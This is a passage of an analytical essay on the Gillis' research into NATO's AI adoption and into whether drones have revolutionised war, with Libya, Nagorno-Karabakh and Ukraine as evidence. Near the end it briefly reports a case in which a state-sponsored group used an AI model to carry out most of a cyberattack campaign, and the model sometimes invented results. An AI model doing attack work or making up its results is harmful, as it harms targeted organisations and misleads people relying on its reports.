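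Missiroli was more worried than Gilli about the balance of power. He thought emerging and disruptive technologies (NATO's label for AI, autonomy and similar fields) could change it, even though their military use had so far been limited. He also pointed out that states and armed groups could combine readily available technologies to attack civilians and critical infrastructure. Gilli's point that commercial technology fails against simple countermeasures applies less to such attacks, because power stations and hospitals usually have weaker defences than armies.

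Hill and Nadia Marsan, a colleague in NATO's legal office, contributed a chapter on international law and military AI, and Hill's 2020 essay grew out of their work together. He wrote that the allies broadly agreed that existing international law applies to military AI, but that it was unclear whether they would apply it in the same way. France's principles were respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human commanders. The US Department of Defense wanted its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two allies could endorse similar principles and still disagree about a particular system. Hill feared that this uncertainty would undermine the trust allies need to fight together.

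Data was his main example. AI systems need large amounts of it, but Europe and North America had no agreed approach to who owns data and who may use it. NATO could build on its members' experience of exchanging secret information and on their recent agreement to share battlefield evidence for prosecuting foreign terrorist fighters. In both cases, members expected each country to act within its own legal framework rather than adopting a single body of law. Hill's account makes law and trust look like complements too, because an ally's data is useless to the others if that ally cannot lawfully share it.

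Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, another brief of the same month, separated three ways in which NATO might lose its technological lead:

- Imitation: adversaries copy the alliance's most advanced weapons.
- Innovation: they develop the next generation of weapons first.
- Disruption: countries without an old defence industry use AI, quantum computing or additive manufacturing (3D printing) to weaken NATO's forces more cheaply.

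The Gillis considered all three threats real, but argued that the complexity of modern technology had made each harder to carry out, especially for ships and aircraft that must operate against capable opponents. They advised NATO to make its investments more targeted, use each ally's industrial strengths and experiment with new technologies before integrating them into its forces.

Their theory of imitation fits the first two challenges well, since both require a rival to build an advanced weapon. It fits disruption less well, because disruptive weapons are meant to avoid the complexity of building advanced ones, for example by letting a country sink warships without building its own.

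### The strategy paper of 2020

In December 2020 Gilli returned to the subject in a longer research paper, *"NATO-Mation"*, written with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. The foreword is by General André Lanata, a French air force officer who led Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. He opened by calling AI "a game changer for military affairs".

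Lanata was describing what AI would bring, while Gilli's 2019 brief, which wrote of "combat-ineffective technologies", described AI as it then was. Lanata saw the same difficulty as Gilli. He wrote that the commercial sector would supply the technology, and that the real question was whether NATO could change its organisation, culture and procedures enough to benefit from it. He recommended planning for AI with the military's standard checklist of doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and interoperability, of which only materiel is mainly about equipment.

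Gilli and Lanata differed more over speed. Gilli had expected competent forces to move slowly, while Lanata wanted NATO to reorganise "with a prime focus on speed" and to use new software before it became obsolete. Lanata considered ethical reflection essential but did not want it to delay research.

The paper proposed a "3S" strategy, which Lanata compared to his command's motto, "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up towards Full Scale Continuous Innovation". He wanted NATO to begin with commercially mature applications that would quickly prove their value, then spread them across the alliance. This is compatible with Gilli's warning about commercial technology in combat if the first applications are for offices and headquarters.

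The study called for innovators to be "protected and nurtured", and Lanata borrowed the phrase to describe an innovation branch that ACT had already set up. He added that NATO needed talent and technology to expand its use of AI, and a strategic approach to data, computing capacity and communications. ACT had formed a group of data experts, and its laboratory was testing AI that searched public datasets for information useful in planning missions.

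Lanata hoped the study would inform a NATO strategy on AI. But he wrote that many of the study's proposals closely matched work his command was already doing, and that the study would help him argue for continuing that work. The resemblance between the paper and NATO's later policy is therefore weak evidence that the paper influenced the policy.

### NATO's strategies of 2021 and 2024

When Hill wrote in April 2020, NATO had no agreed policy on AI. NATO set up an Innovation Board and an Innovation Unit that year, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation*. In October 2021 it published its first AI strategy, approved by all 30 members. David van Weel, Missiroli's successor, told an audience in Washington that Western militaries were "late to the party" in creating AI and risked unforeseen consequences if they adopted systems made for the commercial sector, Air & Space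 Forces Magazine reported.

In NATO's 2021 strategy, the allies aimed to encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect their own AI technology and guard against malicious use by others. They recognised that companies and universities led the field, and said that NATO would need skilled staff, secure data infrastructure and cyber defences. This is close to Gilli's advice on complements. In 2021 NATO also adopted a policy on using data, according to a timeline in Nguyen (2024), *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*.

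The allies also committed themselves to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Gilli had wanted NATO's values to shape the new age, but the American principles that Hill had listed are a more obvious source for the wording. All six except lawfulness correspond closely to those principles, with "equitable" becoming bias mitigation. The strategy credits existing "Allied approaches".

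Testing was to involve the accelerator DIANA, which did not yet exist in 2021. That year the allies wrote only that national test centres under it "could" support their plans.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The allies now considered it vital to use such technologies "as soon as possible". They planned to test AI through DIANA's network of affiliated centres, retrain staff, place technical experts closer to military operations and include AI in NATO's defence planning process. Through that process, members commit to providing particular capabilities. The allies promised "measurable steps", but the published text contains no figures or deadlines, so it is hard to judge whether they have kept to the plan.

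The clearest trace of Gilli's own contribution is the definition of AI in the NATO Foundation's *The Alliance in the loop* (2021), which is based partly on conference talks by Gilli and three other speakers. The foundation does not make NATO policy.

### Adoption by late 2026

Some of NATO's first AI tools started small. Allied Command Transformation developed AI FELIX, a program that classifies and labels documents so that staff can find them. It has tagged NATO's entire document archive, has spread to several commands, and should eventually support more than 20,000 users. A companion program, AIDA, lets staff query NATO's records in ordinary language. This is much the path that Lanata recommended, though it began with paperwork, where mistakes do little harm and no enemy is jamming the signal.

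Cyber defence has gone further. OpenAI provides models to NATO's core institutions through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), and reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much safer the networks have become. Dylan Browne, who runs the agency, said it would learn more about the "underlying economics" of the models as adoption grew, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). The evidence of results is clearer at the European Union's cyber agency, which used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions. Fixes for all four have been published.

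The alliance has also begun to experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In November 2026, NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help during Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn with an emphasis on human oversight, as Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

More ambitious plans are at an earlier stage. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, NATO's leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared "warfighting cloud". Browne has described the cloud as a digital environment that would link command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines. In the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara*, LeAnne Noelani Howard warned that allies might find it harder to agree on these projects than on others, and urged them to make progress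 in months rather than years.

Browne also urged faster adoption of military technology in November, and said the NCIA planned to offer suppliers €2.7 billion in business over two years, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption*. The sum covers cybersecurity, cloud computing, command systems and space as well as AI. The same month, the North Atlantic Council met leaders of the NATO Innovation Fund, the alliance's venture capital fund, to discuss support for defence innovation.

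Also in November, NATO released its first alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks, including 5G, 6G and satellites, which it expects to improve AI-based command. In February 2019, Gilli had told the alliance to start thinking about infrastructure. NATO took more than seven years to agree on a common strategy for the networks, which supports the claim that complements arrive slowly, but also means that NATO did not prepare for them as early as Gilli had advised.

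Adoption remains uneven among the European allies, according to ICDS, and the agreement on values has weakened. The Europeans had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would stay within NATO's common principles. ICDS writes that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China, and now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. Gilli had presented NATO-mation as a way to preserve the alliance's military superiority and its values. The brief does not discuss what the allies should do if the member that supplies most of the technology no longer agrees with the others on how to use it.

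## Drones, Ukraine and the case against a revolution in war, 2022 to 2026

In 2016 the Gillis cited Turkey as a country that could not build its own Predator. By 2020 Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones had fought in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and some commentators were calling them a game changer. The Gillis replied in *International Security*, with Antonio Calcara, Raffaele Marchetti and Ivan Zaccagnini.

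In "Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War", Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested and rejected three common claims: that drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let weak forces match strong ones, and that precise strikes from a distance make close combat unnecessary. But they conceded that drones had worked in conventional wars where some sceptics, including the Gillis in 2016, had not expected them to.

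### The hider-finder competition

The theory adapts the work of Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist who argued that firepower has been so deadly since the First World War that troops survive only through cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between different arms. Calcara and colleagues date a similar change in the air to the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made aircraft far easier to find and destroy. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel lost fifty aircraft in three days.

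Since then, attacking aircraft and air defences have been in a hider-finder competition, in which each side tries to detect the other while staying hidden. These aims conflict. A radar must transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions give away its position. An aircraft must cross open sky, where it is much easier to detect than a missile launcher in a forest. To get through a good air defence, an attacker needs reconnaissance to locate the radars, decoys to make them switch on, jammers to disrupt them and missiles to destroy them, in the right order. A drone can do some of these jobs but not the whole sequence.

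The advantage can shift from one side to the other without any new aircraft. In early 2020 Turkish forces in Idlib, in northern Syria, located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, until the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper. In Libya that May, air-defence crews switched off their radars and aimed with optical sensors, so Turkish jamming no longer worked against them. They shot down several drones.

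### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

The article covers drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, the class of the TB2 and the American Reaper. It gives these losses, although some of the figures also include smaller types:

| War | Drone losses |
|---|---|
| Libya, Tripoli government, early 2019 to mid-2020 | 22 of 24 |
| Libya, Khalifa Haftar's forces, same period | Between a third and a half of an estimated 20 to 30 |
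| Syria, drones disabled by Russian air defences, 2018 to 2020 | More than 150 |
| Syria, Turkish drones over Idlib, March 2020 | 10 in a few days |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan, autumn 2020 | 26, including 2 TB2s and 15 loitering munitions |

Libya is the best test because the same aircraft failed and then succeeded. In 2019 Haftar's forces, equipped with Russian-made Pantsir air defences, destroyed nearly all of the Tripoli government's new TB2s within months. That November Turkey sent Tripoli Hawk missiles, advanced jammers and trained people. The missiles shot down Haftar's Chinese drones, the jammers disrupted his radars, and the TB2s could operate again.

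The losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the count includes crashes and 16 of Tripoli's 22 losses came in the first half of 2020, when its forces were breaking Haftar's siege of the city. A side can evidently lose most of its drones and still benefit from them, since no pilot dies and a patron can send more.

In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan turned old Antonov An-2 light aircraft into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, and Azerbaijan struck the radars with loitering munitions and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around sixty air-defence systems early in the war, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. Calcara and colleagues attribute these losses to Armenia's obsolete equipment and poor training, and to Turkish support for Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan was also the richer side. The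 two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million.

The decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, was fought at close range. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched to the city for five days through forests and ravines, and fog kept Azerbaijan's drones out of the fighting. The battle refutes the claim that close combat is over, which was the weakest of the three claims.

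The article shows that drones did not win these wars by themselves. That is a demanding standard, since tanks and aircraft carriers don't win wars by themselves either, and a weapon that needs a great deal of support can still change how armies fight.

### What a radar sees

The companion article in *Security Studies*, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), tests whether large drones can evade modern air defences. It examines the three features that supposedly protect them: small size, low altitude and low speed.

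Large drones can have wider wingspans than fighter jets. A TB2's is 12 metres, against 9.5 for an F-16. Radar detection depends on an object's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects back, and shape affects this more than size does. Three square plates only 15 centimetres wide that meet in a corner can have a cross-section of 21 square metres. Missiles and cameras under a drone's wings add more reflections.

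Reducing the cross-section also helps less than one might expect. In the standard radar equation, detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Here R is the range and σ is the cross-section. Halving σ therefore shortens the range by only about 16%, and even a 99% cut shortens it by about 68%. Calcara and colleagues give almost the same figures. Because the range falls so slowly, designers of stealth aircraft aim to reduce the cross-section by a factor of a thousand or more.

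Flying low helps more, because the curve of the earth hides the aircraft. A ground radar that can detect an aircraft flying at 10,000 metres from over 400 kilometres away will detect one flying at 200 metres from only about 80 kilometres. But airborne radars remove much of this advantage, flying low puts a drone within range of guns, and the drone's missiles reach only about 10 kilometres. Flying slowly can also help, because radars often filter out slow objects to avoid tracking birds and cars, but modern computers let operators change the filter.

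The article is less conclusive about attacks by large numbers of drones. A Pantsir can fire 750 rounds before reloading, but at its full rate of fire it uses them up in 18 seconds. Calcara and colleagues accept that mass might favour the attacker, and argue only that defenders can use mass too.

They also left out the smallest drones, on the grounds that their short range and light payload limited them "at most, to the tactical level". The war in Ukraine has made this the most important omission in both articles.

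### Large drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed the argument about large drones. Russia shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly twenty TB2s in the first part of the war. A Ukrainian pilot said the TB2s had been very useful against Russian columns in the first days but were "almost useless" once Russia had organised its air defences. Another pilot, quoted by Lawfare, gave the American Gray Eagle a 90% chance of being shot down.

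On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from behind Russia's air defences, having smuggled them into the country in trucks and brought them close to the bases where Russia kept its strategic bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to twenty aircraft and destroyed about ten. The attack fits the idea of hiding and finding, but it used the kind of drone that the two articles had excluded.

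### Small drones at the front

The typical weapon at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers through its camera. It often costs only a few hundred dollars. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In a RUSI study published the month before, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones.

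The same study found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Even at an 80% failure rate, the five drones needed on average for one to arrive cost much less than an anti-tank guided missile. A cheap drone can therefore be worth using despite a loss rate that would be disastrous for manned aircraft.

Jamming caused many of these failures, and both sides looked for ways around it. From 2024 Russia increasingly used drones connected to the pilot by a thin optical fibre. They send no radio signal, so an enemy cannot jam or intercept them, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

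Another solution is to let software steer the last part of the flight. In a March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These rough figures suggest that one or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine.

Defenders have adapted too. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of at least 1,000 interceptor drones a day, largely to stop Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones without using missiles that cost far more than their targets. Calcara and colleagues had anticipated something similar in 2022, when they described a "sort of aerial minefield" of autonomous aircraft that would fly at incoming drones.

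NATO countries now face the same problem at home. In the Polish-language essay *Wyścig dronów*, Marszałkowski (2025) connects the debate over whether drones are an evolution or a revolution to recent violations of allied airspace, including Poland's.

### Is it a revolution?

Small drones have changed the daily conduct of the war more than any other weapon. They make it dangerous to move vehicles or gather troops near the front, and they allowed Ukraine to inflict heavy losses while short of shells. Naval drones and missiles helped Ukraine, which has hardly any warships, push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. These results look like the levelling effect that the Gillis had denied.

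It also weakens their argument about complements. In 2016 they described a surveillance drone that needed satellites and several hundred specialists. An FPV team is a few people with a radio link and a reconnaissance drone. FPV drones still need complements, but many of these are cheap and anyone can buy them.

CNAS (2024) found that drones had given neither army in Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. Russia quickly adopted commercial and home-made attack drones, but Ukraine could not fully match Russia's military drones because they depended on specifically military technology. This supports the Gillis' view that advanced weapons are hard to copy, but it also shows that simpler ones can spread quickly and matter a great deal.

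*Float like a butterfly, sting like a bee* (Miletich, 2024), a NATO Defense College paper, gives three reasons for calling drones evolutionary: they have not had decisive effects, basic adaptations work against them, and they have not profoundly changed military doctrine. The first two are reasonable, although an innovation that both sides adopt can transform a war without deciding it. The third is harder to accept because armies have had to rethink how they move, supply and protect their troops.

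Evidence from inside the war gives the sceptics more support. Jakub Jajcay, who served in an FPV team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2025 that 43% of its sorties hit the intended target, and that the share fell to between 20 and 30% once he counted cancelled missions. In most successful cases, another weapon had already struck the target. Jajcay thought only a few per cent of missions did something no other weapon could have done. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that drones' share of hits may overstate what they added.

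The sceptics are right that armies still need infantry, artillery, jamming and air defence despite the spread of drones. They are less convincing when they infer that the change has been modest, because thousands of tactical strikes can together affect a whole campaign. The hider-finder theory cannot easily settle the question, since almost any new drone or countermeasure counts as another round of the same competition. The theory explains well why advantages fade but does not predict how much armies will have to change to keep up.

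### Andrea Gilli's position since 2022

In October 2022, Andrea Gilli restated the argument as sole author in *Drone warfare*, a brief for the NATO Defense College (Gilli, 2022). He wrote that a revolution would require drones to penetrate air defences easily, work without extensive support and make close combat increasingly obsolete. By that standard, he concluded, no revolution had occurred, and a radical shift towards cheap, small machines was unwarranted. He recommended more spending on air defence, electronic warfare and training.

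The brief also covered some of what the articles had left out. Gilli expected "toy-like commercial systems" to become more important and make the battlefield deadlier, but not to revolutionise war. He also predicted more counter-drone systems and a larger role for drones on land and at sea. These forecasts have held up well, though whether drones have revolutionised war is disputed. He later returned to large drones with the same coauthors except Marchetti. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) again called the Reaper and the TB2 an evolution.

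In the January 2025 article *NATO, multi-domain operations and the future of the Atlantic alliance*, Gilli, Gilli and Grgic discuss the attempt to coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. NATO's definition of multi-domain operations, which IAI quotes, also includes coordination with non-military activities. Gilli and colleagues warn that these operations could create problems for individual allies and for the alliance as a whole. This concern is consistent with the Gillis' work on systems integration, since connecting the forces of 32 countries is systems integration on a much larger scale.

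The other article, "Weapons of the weak", examines how technological change affects guerrillas' firepower and the outcomes of campaigns against them. According to the University of St Andrews, Andrea and Mauro Gilli wrote it with Costantino Pischedda for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It complements the drone articles because a weapon that cannot defeat a modern air force may still help an armed group wear down a stronger army.

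In October 2026 the Italian website Formiche interviewed Andrea Gilli about NATO's plan for defeating a Russian attack, in *Theory of Victory, cosa c'è davvero di nuovo nella strategia Nato* (Piccioli, 2026). The plan, which General Alexus Grynkewich calls his "theory of victory", is to stop the first assault, wear it down and then break the attacking force. Gilli replied that NATO had long followed this approach, and that a real theory of victory should also explain how NATO's actions would change Russia's behaviour. He thought the plan was probably workable, though very difficult without the United States. He wondered how long NATO could sustain it, and at what intensity, given possible shortages of munitions and electronic warfare. He was still judging military power largely by what supports the weapons, as he had in the NATO-mation brief seven years earlier.

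### The expectations about AI

In their 2019 article on China, the Gillis expected AI only to complement human creativity and intuition, and thought its military use would require long trial and error.

The first expectation was too cautious, because AI has done much of the skilled work itself in three cases. By July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require original proofs. That November the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. People mostly chose targets and approved major steps, though only a few of the attacks succeeded and the model sometimes invented results. The third case is the vulnerabilities that the EU's cyber agency found with OpenAI's models in 2026.

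The second expectation has proved more accurate. In February 2024 CNAS still described most drones in Ukraine as piloted by people and not widely networked. A year later Bondar reported large gains from autonomous navigation. Engineers made these gains by repeatedly testing equipment against a real enemy, as the Gillis would have expected, but the process was faster than "long" suggests. Steering a drone to a target that a person has chosen is also a narrow task, much easier than running an air campaign, and a mistake costs a few hundred dollars.

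No country is publicly known to have used AI to copy an advanced weapon yet, so any judgement about whether AI also weakens the Gillis' theory of imitation is an inference. AI should make theft easier, since it can help thieves break into networks and search the files they steal. But it cannot recover tacit knowledge from those files, because nobody wrote that knowledge down. It might instead help engineers rediscover it by suggesting designs, running simulations and working out why a test failed.

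AI would probably help imitators most with software. The Gillis treated complex software as one of the main obstacles to copying a fighter, and AI can already find defects in code. For engines and stealth coatings, an imitator would still have to make parts and test them until they fail, though AI could reduce the number of attempts. If so, the imitator would catch up sooner, and most of the remaining delay would come from manufacturing and testing.
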